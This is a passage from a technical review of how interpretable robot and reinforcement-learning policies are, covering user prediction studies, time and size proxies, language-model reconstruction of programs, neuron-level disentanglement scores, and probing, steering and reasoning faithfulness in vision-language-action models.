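The experiment tested whether mistakes make good teaching material. One group practised by predicting the robot's route, and another also explained their predictions. A third group saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it and corrected it. Thirty-nine people took a test immediately afterwards, and 30 of them took another about a day later. The researcher counted correct routes and measured how much less reward each participant's route earned than the best one.

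The results supported none of the six hypotheses. The teaching method had no significant effect on either measure in either test. Both groups that wrote explanations gave more correct answers in the later test than in the first, while the group that only predicted got worse. This difference wasn't significant and could easily be chance, since only 8 to 12 people per group took the later test, but the abstract presents it as a sign of better retention. The choice of robot had a clearer effect. In the first test, participants did much better with the taxi than with a robot that sometimes rides a skateboard, and that robot's costs are harder to tell apart. Of the 25 people who gave explanations, 15 reasoned mainly about costs and trade-offs, and they generally predicted better than the others.

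The participants who predicted well had learned something true about the robot, but they had never read its policy. They would have given the same answers whether a table, a tree or a neural network had produced the routes. A definition based on prediction alone therefore can't distinguish a readable policy from an opaque one whose behaviour people have been taught well. This is a problem for anyone who uses "interpretable" to describe the policy itself, but not for Puiutta and Veith, whose definition is about explanations that let ordinary people predict behaviour.

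People can also predict correctly for the wrong reason. Delfosse and colleagues' first Pong policies lined up their paddle with the opponent's and largely ignored the ball. Someone who watched a few games would probably conclude that the policy's paddle follows the ball, and would predict nearly every move correctly until the opponent disappeared from the screen. Prediction tests are more informative if they include situations where plausible rules lead to different moves, but the test designer has to think of those rules.

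How people learned to predict a robot's behavior matters a lot for a claim that its policy is interpretable, though it doesn't matter to a picker who only needs to know when the robot will stop. Correct predictions support such a claim when people had only the policy and its inputs to work from, as in Paleja and colleagues' experiment.

### Time and size as proxies

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, complained that the field had too few tools for comparing different types of policy, such as a tree and a program. In their 2025 paper, Kohler and colleagues proposed such a tool. It has three steps:

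1. Distil trained neural networks into simpler policies.
2. Rewrite every policy as a plain Python program that carries out one operation after another, without loops or operations on whole arrays.
3. Run each program on the same processors for 100 episodes, and record the average time per decision and the program's size in bytes.

Time is a proxy for the effort of working out one action, and size is a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. These are Lipton's two forms of simulatability.

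Kohler and colleagues produced about 35,000 policies for classic control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. They used 15 variants: linear policies, ordinary decision trees of five sizes, oblique trees of five sizes (whose tests compare a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold), and neural networks with two layers of 2, 4, 8 or 16 units.

The results changed when the policies were rewritten as programs that do every multiplication and every test as a separate step. Before the rewrite, policies of the same type nearly always got similar scores, however many parameters they had. A likely reason is that software libraries multiply whole arrays in one fast operation, so the fixed time it takes to call the library hides the difference between a small policy and a larger one. A tree with 128 nodes would then look as easy to follow as one with four, which contradicts earlier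 research in which people rated models of different sizes differently. Comparisons between types would also be unfair, because one library may be faster than another.

After rewriting, trees did better than networks on time, because a decision follows only one path through a tree. Networks could do better on size, because a printout of a tree includes every branch. In the four-action version of Lunar Lander, for example, a network with two layers of four units has 76 weights and offsets, while a tree with 128 leaves has 127 tests and 128 actions.

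To find out which tasks allow interpretable policies, Kohler and colleagues trained a model to predict the scores of their best policies from features of the task. The number of inputs accounted for 81 per cent of the feature importance in predicting time and 36 per cent in predicting size. This is partly because each extra input to a linear policy adds a multiplication for every action. The reward earned by the original network also helped predict size. The exact percentages may not mean much, because the study included only 16 tasks.

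They also compared their metrics with verification time, because Barceló and colleagues rate models by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about them, such as whether the lander could ever push towards the ground when it is already close to it. Kohler and colleagues generated 500 random questions per task, each about a range of states and a range of actions, and recorded how long a solver took when the answer was "never". The time fell exponentially as the policies became faster or smaller. They tested only neural networks, because trees need a different solver and the times wouldn't have been comparable. The result therefore doesn't show that trees are quicker to verify than networks.

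### Whether the proxies measure interpretability

Kohler and colleagues ran no experiments with people. They argue that their metrics are valid because the metrics lead to the same conclusions as earlier user studies, which found trees easier to understand than models that involve equations. But those studies were about classifiers, not policies that act over time.

The agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. Larger policies of the same type were bound to score worse once each operation had its own place in the program. Across types, the time results match the user studies, while the size results match Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to read than a deep tree. With two metrics and two expectations, most outcomes would have matched at least one expectation. Paleja and colleagues' experiment supports the time metric better, because it involved policies and people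 were faster and more accurate with a tree than with a network.

Running time also probably understates the advantage of trees, because Python multiplies two decimals about as quickly as it compares them, while a person takes longer to multiply them. Size in bytes can even increase when a program becomes easier to read, as when the name "s[0]" is changed to "position". Neither metric reflects whether the inputs mean anything to a person, so a tree that tests single pixels could score the same as one that tests the distance from a skier to a flag. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge a similar problem with counting leaves, since people may find a larger tree more readable if its attributes are clear. They say that user studies are still necessary.

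Programs with loops are especially hard to score. Writing out a loop that runs six times makes that part of the program roughly six times as long and removes the compact form that made it easy to read. Kohler and colleagues note that if the number of repetitions depends on the state, the length of the rewritten program would change from step to step.

These objections matter least when an engineer compares two versions of one policy that use the same inputs, for example before and after pruning. They matter more if a manufacturer uses the metrics to claim that its tree is more interpretable than a competitor's program.

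### Language models as readers

Another proxy is a language model that reads the policy. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, test whether a plain description of a program contains enough information to rebuild it. They use separate instances of GPT-4 for the first three steps:

1. An explainer reads the program and describes it in ordinary language, without going through it line by line.
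2. A verifier checks the description for programming jargon. If it finds any, the explainer writes a new description.
3. A reconstructor receives only the description and a guide to the programming language, and writes a program from them. It makes five attempts, and the best one counts.
4. Ordinary software compares the behaviour of the rebuilt program with that of the original.

The score for n programs is

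(1/n) × Σ B(original, rebuilt),

where B measures similarity from 0 to 1, for example as the share of situations in which both programs choose the same action. The ban on line-by-line descriptions is important, because the explainer could otherwise dictate a neural network weight by weight and give it a perfect score.

Bashir and colleagues first tried ten ordinary programming problems, such as computing factorials. GPT-4 rebuilt all ten plain programs but none of the ten obscure versions, which had won prizes in a contest for unreadable code. The test was easy in one respect, because the word "factorial" is nearly enough information to write the plain program.

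A more relevant test used policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources, train units and fight. A program-writing algorithm wrote twenty of the policies, and human programmers wrote ten. To make the policies harder to read, the researchers added lines that had no effect on behaviour. The table shows the average share of actions on which the original and rebuilt policies agreed.

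| Policies | Original | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by an algorithm | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| Written by people | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

For comparison, the algorithm's policies agreed with a randomly chosen policy from the same set on 73.3% of actions. So with 23 useless lines added, reading the policy and rebuilding it worked no better than picking another policy at random.

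Lopez-Miguel and colleagues asked language models to rate ORCAID's rules. Bashir and colleagues' method gives a more objective result, because anyone can run the rebuilt program. But the rebuilt program can match the original's behaviour even when the description leaves something out. In one example, the original policy used an inner loop to give top priority to training workers. The rebuilt policy lacked that loop but behaved identically, because the player can't afford anything else at the start of the game. If the player had started with more money, the two policies might have behaved differently.

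The method also assumes that useless lines make a policy less interpretable. This is plausible, but Bashir and colleagues didn't test it with people, and they say that user studies should remain the gold standard. GPT-4 may know more about strategy games than a beginner, or less about a specialised programming language than the people who use it every day. Bashir and colleagues also warn against training policies to get a high score, because the system could learn to produce descriptions that help only the reconstructor. A stronger language model would presumably reconstruct more of the obscure programs, which would raise their scores without making them easier for people to understand. The method could still help screen programs before a human study, though Kohler and colleagues consider language models too inefficient for experiments as large as theirs.

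### Whether readable policies perform worse

In 2018, Mania, Guy and Recht showed that linear policies can solve simulated robot tasks for which researchers normally use neural networks. This does not settle whether readable policies perform worse than neural networks, as many people expect, because a simple policy can still be hard to read. A linear policy for the two-legged Walker2d has 102 weights, and few people could say what any one of them is for.

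In 2022, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin proved that a small oblique tree can always solve certain mazes optimally, and concluded that mazes involve no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Kohler and colleagues object that the proof assumes that such trees are interpretable. The trees might well be readable in a flat maze, where a test such as "x + 2y is more than 3" is a straight line across the floor plan, but a test on 17 inputs can't be drawn this way. A proof that a good tree exists doesn't guarantee that a learning algorithm will find it.

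Kohler and colleagues found no type of policy that was best on every task. On Lunar Lander, simplifying the policy up to a point didn't reduce the reward, and the best compromise was a small neural network. On Pong, the best compromise was a tree, whichever proxy they used. Only simple policies solved Pong, perhaps because simpler policies generalise better. Some fairly simple policies also solved HalfCheetah, a running robot with 17 inputs.

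"Solved" is a lenient standard here because Kohler and colleagues lowered some usual thresholds that they considered too strict. Their threshold for HalfCheetah was 3,000 points, while the network that Ringer and Tokic copied for the same robot earned 8,898. A readable policy can therefore count as a success even if it runs much more slowly than the best network.

The reward can also hide differences more important than speed. Paleja and colleagues tested control trees and networks on the Michigan highway for ten episodes each. An unsafe lane change means moving too close to another car or trying to move into a lane that doesn't exist.

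| Policy | Parameters | Average reward | Unsafe lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, 2 leaves, 1 input per formula | 15 | 879 | 14 |
| Tree, 2 leaves, 2 inputs | 23 | 900 | 7 |
| Tree, 4 leaves, 1 input | 33 | 859 | 30 |
| Tree, 4 leaves, 2 inputs | 49 | 911 | 0 |
| Tree, 8 leaves, 1 input | 69 | 872 | 9 |
| Small network | 46 | 907 | 13 |
| Medium network | 862 | 901 | 0 |
| Large network | 71,426 | 897 | 3 |

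The best tree earned the highest reward and made no unsafe lane changes, so on this road a readable policy didn't require giving up reward or safety. The small network earned more than the medium one but made 13 unsafe lane changes, while the medium network made none. The large network was the only policy that braked hard enough for the researchers to count a collision. More parameters didn't reliably make either type of policy safer, and ten episodes are too few to rule out rare accidents.

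The clearest failure is on Seaquest, an Atari submarine game with 180 inputs and 18 actions, which none of Kohler and colleagues' policies solved. The small networks failed along with the trees, so the result doesn't show that trees are worse. Kohler and colleagues tried only small policies copied from existing networks, so a readable policy that solves the game may still exist. But a larger policy would score worse on their proxies, and even a linear policy would need 180 × 18 = 3,240 weights, so it would be hard to read even if it solved the game.

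## Robot policies that remain neural networks

For some tasks, nobody has yet found a tree or program that performs well enough, so the policy remains a neural network. A person may still be able to understand parts of it. Researchers have tried to understand networks small enough to examine neuron by neuron, and models so large that researchers can only search for parts that seem meaningful.

### Small networks

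Lechner and colleagues introduced neural circuit policies in 2020, a year after publishing a design for worm-inspired robot controllers. A neural circuit policy is a compact network in which differential equations govern how each neuron's state changes over time. It includes a layer of "command neurons", which researchers can try to match to the robot's actions.

Having few neurons doesn't guarantee that anyone can say what each one does. Two neurons may share a job, or one may take part in several. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, measure how far a network avoids this. Their method has three steps:

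1. Run the trained policy, and record the robot's state and every neuron's value at each moment.
2. For each neuron, fit a decision tree that predicts its value from the state. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions, such as "the pendulum hangs to the left and is swinging clockwise", and counts as one strategy.
3. Train a classifier that works backwards from the neuron's value to the path, so that software can name the strategy on a real robot, where the full state may not be available.

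Each tree describes a single neuron, whereas a distilled tree copies the policy's actions.

From these paths, Wang and colleagues compute three scores. Let zᵢ be the value of neuron i, and let Pₖ record whether the robot is on path k. The first score is how much a neuron's value varies while the robot stays on one path:

(1/n) Σᵢ (1/Kᵢ) Σₖ Var(zᵢ/Zᵢ on path k)

Here n is the number of neurons, Kᵢ the number of paths in neuron i's tree, and Zᵢ the neuron's range. A lower variance is better. If a neuron always has the value 0.8 when a leg is on the ground and 0.2 when the leg is in the air, the variance is zero.

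The second score, the mutual information gap, is high if each strategy has one neuron that clearly stands out as its sign. Mutual information, I, is how much one quantity reveals about another, and entropy, H, is how much there is to know. For each path, the formula compares the most informative neuron, i*, with the runner-up:

(1/K) Σₖ [ I(zᵢ*; Pₖ) − maxⱼ { I(zⱼ; Pₖ) − I(zⱼ; Pₖ; P⁽ʲ⁾) } ] / H(Pₖ)

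K is the total number of paths, and P⁽ʲ⁾ is the path that neuron j tracks best. The term containing P⁽ʲ⁾ corrects for strategies that overlap, such as moving forward fast and moving forward slowly. If the robot spends half its time on a path, whether it is on that path at a given moment is one bit of information. If the best neuron provides 0.9 bits of this and the second-best provides 0.3, the path contributes 0.6 before the correction.

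Modularity, the third score, is high if each neuron tracks only one strategy. With k* as the path that neuron i tracks best, it is

(1/n) Σᵢ [ 1 − Σₖ≠ₖ* { I(zᵢ; Pₖ) − I(zᵢ; Pₖ; Pₖ*) }² / ((K − 1) × I(zᵢ; Pₖ*)²) ].

Again without the correction, a neuron that carries 0.8 bits of information about one path, and 0.2 and 0.4 bits about two others, scores 1 − (0.04 + 0.16)/(2 × 0.64), or about 0.84.

Wang and colleagues compared six kinds of network on balancing a pendulum, making the simulated HalfCheetah robot run, and keeping a simulated car in its lane using camera images. They also measured the trees. Lage and colleagues had earlier found that people respond faster and are more satisfied when explanations have fewer cases, shorter cases and fewer new terms. The table gives the mutual information gap and the number of cases (paths) per neuron on the two harder tasks.

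| Network | HalfCheetah: gap | HalfCheetah: cases | Driving: gap | Driving: cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.18 | 5.7 | 0.14 | 4.9 |
| Gated recurrent unit | 0.18 | 5.8 | 0.16 | 3.9 |
| Long short-term memory | 0.15 | 5.6 | 0.20 | 4.3 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.19 | 6.0 | 0.16 | 5.3 |
| Closed-form continuous-time | 0.16 | 5.9 | 0.14 | 5.5 |
| Neural circuit policy | 0.22 | 3.9 | 0.39 | 4.1 |

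Neural circuit policies had the largest mutual information gap on both tasks, and on HalfCheetah they needed far fewer cases. In driving, the gated recurrent unit did slightly better on all three measures of explanation size. The ranking by mutual information gap agreed fairly well with the rankings by explanation size, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.77 in driving. But the correlations are based on only six networks, so they could easily be due to chance. Both kinds of ranking also depend on the same trees. A neuron that responds to something simple will have a small tree and will probably be easy to match to a path, so some agreement was likely anyway.

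Examples of individual neurons are more persuasive than the averages. In the neural circuit policy for HalfCheetah, one neuron's activity rises and falls with the gait, and its decision tree separates standing from flight using the position of the back thigh and the speed of the front shin. Another neuron is most active when a foot touches down too early or the robot is about to flip forward. An engineer could monitor this neuron for early warning of a fall.

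A high score is therefore some evidence of decomposability, because it suggests that people can state what the intermediate values mean. It has no bearing on simulatability, since the arithmetic is the same whatever the neurons track. The meanings also depend on which state variables the researchers gave the tree. If a driving neuron responded to glare on the road, a tree given only the car's position and heading could relate the neuron's activity only to those variables. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen states may not capture what the policy has learned. All three scores measure association, so a neuron could track the gait perfectly and have little effect on the legs.

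### The largest policies

A vision-language-action model begins as a vision-language model trained on images and text from the internet, which engineers then train further on recorded robot movements. An encoder turns the camera image into tokens, each a long list of numbers, and the words of the instruction become tokens of the same kind. The tokens pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, a feed-forward step processes each token separately, and both steps add their results to the token's list. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes how the last stage differs between models. OpenVLA and π0-FAST output special action tokens, which software decodes into robot commands. In π0 and π0.5, a second network called the action expert starts from random movements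 and refines them in several steps, using information from the first network's layers.

OpenVLA has seven billion parameters. A person doing one multiplication per parameter, at ten seconds each, would need about 2,200 years. Models this large aren't simulatable, so any claim that they are interpretable has to be based on understanding their parts.

### Finding features inside the model

One way to look for meaningful parts relies on the vocabulary that the model had before its robot training. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the output of a feed-forward step as

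FFN(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

where x is the token's list of numbers, fᵢ(x) is how strongly neuron i responds to it, and wᵢ is a fixed list that the neuron adds in proportion. Because wᵢ has the same format as the model's final output, software can compute which words it would make most likely. For one neuron in the vision-language model behind π0, the top words include "mouse", "keyboard", "keys" and the French "clavier".

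Häon and colleagues sampled ten neurons per layer and counted a neuron as having a pattern if at least four of its top 30 words had something in common. Patterns were about as frequent after robot training as before, although the robot model outputs only actions. Four words in 30 is a lenient standard, and some patterns were superficial, such as variable names from computer code.

Linear probes start from a quantity that people have chosen. A probe estimates it from the average x of the tokens' lists at some layer:

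estimate = w · x + b

Training sets w and b from labelled examples. The concept directions that Sagar and colleagues used are similar. Buurmeijer and colleagues trained probes on four models and tested them on a held-out tenth of the data. The probes accounted for 81 to 100 per cent of the variation in the position of the robot's hand and 53 to 99 per cent of the variation in its orientation. They were less accurate for the action the model was about to take. Most of the models receive the robot's position as an input, so it isn't surprising that a probe can recover it from inside the model.

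A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained more than 520 autoencoders on five vision-language-action models. Each autoencoder was allowed 64 active features from a set four or eight times as large as the token's list of activations. The researchers matched features to 79 concepts about motion, objects and space by comparing how active each feature was in tasks that involved the concept and tasks that didn't.

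Their results show that an autoencoder can reproduce most of the variation in a policy's activations without preserving its behaviour. When they averaged π0.5's activations over the 50 tokens of an action sequence, an autoencoder reproduced more than 95 per cent of the variation, but putting the reconstruction back into the model reduced its success rate from 90 to 3 per cent. The lost variation included the information that distinguishes approaching an object from gripping it. An autoencoder that handled each token separately kept most of the performance, with a success rate of 81 per cent in a later comparison.

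### From finding a feature to changing it

A probe can decode information that the policy hardly uses, so its accuracy doesn't show that a robot follows instructions. Grant and colleagues used a probe on a model's late layers to identify the kind of instruction it had received, with over 99 per cent accuracy. Yet when they instructed π0.5 not to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 attempts, compared with 26 of 30 with the normal instruction. OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, succeeded without any instruction in 96 per cent of attempts on a set of tasks where the scene makes the goal obvious, but in only 12 per cent on a set where the same scene allows several goals.

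To test whether a feature affects the robot's actions, researchers change the feature and observe what the robot does. Häon and colleagues picked 10 or 20 neurons whose top words suggested "fast" or "slow", and held their responses constant while OpenVLA carried out ten long tasks in LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. The robot's hand moved on average 28 per cent further with the "fast" neurons active than with the "slow" ones. Reported effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, so the effect was large in some configurations and absent or slightly reversed in at least one.

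They then tested π0-FAST on a physical UR5 arm. They trained the model on 75 recordings of the arm putting a toy penguin in a basket, some with a high lift and some with a low one, and 120 recordings of it moving a toy seal at different speeds. None of the instructions mentioned height or speed. Activating "low" neurons produced the lowest lifts in ten attempts, and activating "slow" neurons produced the slowest commanded movements. Activating these neurons had more effect than adding "low" or "slow" to the instruction, and activating random neurons had little effect. But activating "high" and "fast" neurons made hardly any difference. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unaltered commands while the researchers recorded what the altered model would have commanded, so the result doesn't show how the arm would have moved with the "slow" neurons active throughout.

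Häon and colleagues also report that a neuron's meaning can shift between tasks and models. A name that fits a neuron in one warehouse may therefore be wrong in another. They also report that a group of "slow" neurons may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

Buurmeijer and colleagues use a probe to decide how large the change should be. If the estimate is above an upper limit, the software adds to each token

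u = (limit − estimate) × w / |w|²

which is the smallest change that brings the estimate down to the limit. Suppose the list had only two numbers, with w = (3, 4), and the probe estimated a lift of 0.15 metres where the limit is 0.10. Then u is −0.05 × (3, 4)/25, or (−0.006, −0.008), and the new estimate is exactly 0.10. If the estimate is already within limits, nothing changes.

They tested this on a physical arm with π0.5, using 50 attempts per method for each task. The arm had to pick up a full coffee mug by the handle rather than the rim, choose a banana over a metal fork for a blender, and choose a glass bowl over a plastic one for an oven. The table shows how often it did so.

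| Method | Mug handle | Banana | Glass bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 14% | 52% | 48% |
| Changed instruction | 46% | 40% | 62% |
| Neurons chosen by their words | 38% | 64% | 94% |
| Probe-based change | 74% | 100% | 100% |

These are strong results for a method that adds about 1 per cent to the computing time, and good evidence that the probe's direction affects the choice of object. However, 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6 per cent. The formula controls the probe's estimate exactly but the arm only approximately, and Buurmeijer and colleagues say that the method doesn't guarantee safety.

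A change can also help for reasons that nobody understands. In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell successful from failed attempts by π0.5 from its activations, then pushed the activations along the direction that separated the two. Average success on 15 altered LIBERO tasks rose from 44 to 66 per cent. They chose which way to push by trial, and on six tasks they pushed towards the side that the classifier associated with failure. Success on one of these rose from 39 to 90 per cent, so it would be wrong to label the direction "failure". They suggest that it represents some factor of which a task may need more or less, and they note that a direction can predict an outcome without causing it.

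Engineers can choose which parts of a policy to retrain without knowing what those parts compute. In *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025) looked for the 20 attention heads (separate units within the attention step) whose activations best predicted a new task's actions, and retrained only those heads and the associated feed-forward layers. On a real robot arm, this usually worked better than a standard method that adapts all the heads. The result shows that some heads matter more than others for a task.

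### Replaying one task during another

Grant and colleagues tried a much larger intervention. They recorded a model's activations during one task, such as putting soup in a basket, and wrote them into the model at each step of a different task in a different scene. The robot should look for the soup in the new scene if the activations represented the goal, and repeat the old path if they represented a movement.

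π0.5 repeated the path. Its actions were closer to the recorded task's than to the present one's 99.6 per cent of the time, over 1,968 pairings. The figure was also above 96 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT and a model called X-VLA, but only 57 per cent for GR00T N1.5 and 52 per cent for SmolVLA. These percentages leave out steps where the action was about equally close to both tasks. Such steps were rare for π0.5 but made up 60 per cent of the total for X-VLA, so the result for X-VLA is much weaker than it looks.

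The researchers repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a physical UR10e arm and two tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. With the block-stacking recording active, the arm stacked blocks in 26 of 26 attempts even though it was instructed to move the toy. With the toy recording active and the instruction to stack blocks, it moved the toy in 18 of 26. Without a recording it never did the wrong task, and with a random change of the same size it did so once in 48 attempts. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. The arm went to the old position in all 50 attempts, even when its gripper closed on nothing.

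Grant and colleagues conclude that these models learn movements tied to fixed coordinates, which would explain why they do badly when objects move slightly. The activations they replaced do seem to encode movements this way. But in π0.5 those activations came from near the end of the action expert's 18 layers, where the network has presumably already located the object and largely worked out the movement, so replaying them would repeat that movement. Without the replayed activations, the same policy did reach for the object in its new place. The experiment therefore shows what those late layers represent, but not how far the whole policy depends on fixed positions.

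### Written reasoning before an action

Some vision-language-action models write a short text before they act. A driving model might write that a tree blocks its lane, that the next lane is clear, and that it will therefore change lanes. Anyone can read this text without a probe, but it is hard to know whether the text has anything to do with the action.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, separate reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the policy selects its action. Their strict definition involves an intervention. Let o be the camera image, a the action and z₁ to z_K the steps of the text. If someone replaces step zₖ with z′ₖ, then faithfulness requires

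p(a | do(zₖ = z′ₖ), o, earlier steps) = E[ p(a | z_K) ],

where the average is over the later steps that follow from z′ₖ. In other words, the change must reach the action through the rest of the text, and the image must have no other route to it. Overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" should make the car turn right.

Foutter and colleagues consider it generally impractical to train for this condition directly, so they train a second model, Pinocchio, to check whether the text fits the scene, whether each step fits the one before, and whether the trajectory fits the text. Every faithful policy would pass a perfect version of this check, but so could a policy that chose its action separately and wrote text to match. Using the check as a reward improved their faithfulness measure by 4 and 18 per cent over two other training methods. It also made the policy 1.6 times as responsive to artificially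 altered scenes as an existing model. This is a useful improvement, but altering the scene could change the text and the action by separate routes.

They also examined the driving model Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. For 200 samples, an annotator judged whether each version's text fitted the scene, and the researchers compared the trajectories with those of expert drivers. The trajectories often improved even when the text was no better or was worse. This suggests that the text doesn't fully determine the driving, but it isn't conclusive, since training could have improved how the model turns the same text into a trajectory.

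*Fast ECoT* (2025) describes a more direct test. The researchers made a robot model act after only the first few steps of its reasoning and measured how much the action differed from its usual one. A large difference suggests that the action depends on the missing steps. The difference was comparatively small when the model acted with no reasoning at all, probably, the researchers think, because it was built on OpenVLA, which had learned to act without reasoning. Even a large difference would have been ambiguous, because cutting the text short also changes the form of the model's input. Replacing a true statement in the reasoning with a false one of the same length would be a better test.

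*Do What You Say* (2025) is about a different gap, between a robot's written plan and the results of its actions. If a robot plans to pick up a cup and then does so, there is no such gap, but it might have picked up the cup whatever the plan was.

Written reasoning isn't post hoc in the usual sense, since the policy produces it before acting. It resembles a concept bottleneck, except that the action can also depend directly on the image. How the network turns the text or image into motor commands is as hard to interpret as it would be without the written reasoning.

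### Whether causal features make a policy partly interpretable

Häon and colleagues regard the neurons they found as interpretable components of the policy, and they have a reasonable case. Unlike a surrogate tree, a "slow" neuron is part of the network that moves the arm. Changing it and watching the arm slow down is better evidence than a heat map that only looks plausible. If interpretability comes in degrees, as Nauta and colleagues and many others hold, then knowing what 20 neurons do makes the policy somewhat more interpretable. Glanois and colleagues' practice of judging each component separately also supports their view.

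The opposing view is that these are post hoc findings about an opaque policy. Researchers named the features themselves, and the findings cover very little of the model. When Grant and colleagues removed single features, 28 to 92 per cent of the concept and task combinations they tried showed no effect, depending on the model, probably because several features carry the same information. So an inspector who knows every named feature still can't work out what the robot will do in a new aisle, or rule out that an unnamed feature will matter there.

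The second view is right about the policy as a whole. A person who knows that certain neurons slow the arm down knows something true about how the policy works, which is more than most explanations of a network provide. But a buyer told that a policy is "interpretable" would expect a rule that accounts for the robot's actions. "A policy with some identified causal features" would be an accurate description.

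The case changes slightly if the intervention stays switched on, because Buurmeijer and colleagues' correction is then part of the policy. An engineer can read the same steps that the robot executes: estimate the lift, compare it with the limit, and subtract the excess. The correction resembles the readable step in Wen and colleagues' kitchen robot, except that the kitchen robot's tree chooses the skill, while the correction only influences a network that makes the choice. With the correction for the coffee mug active, the arm still gripped the rim in 26 per cent of attempts, and an engineer could not tell why from reading the correction.
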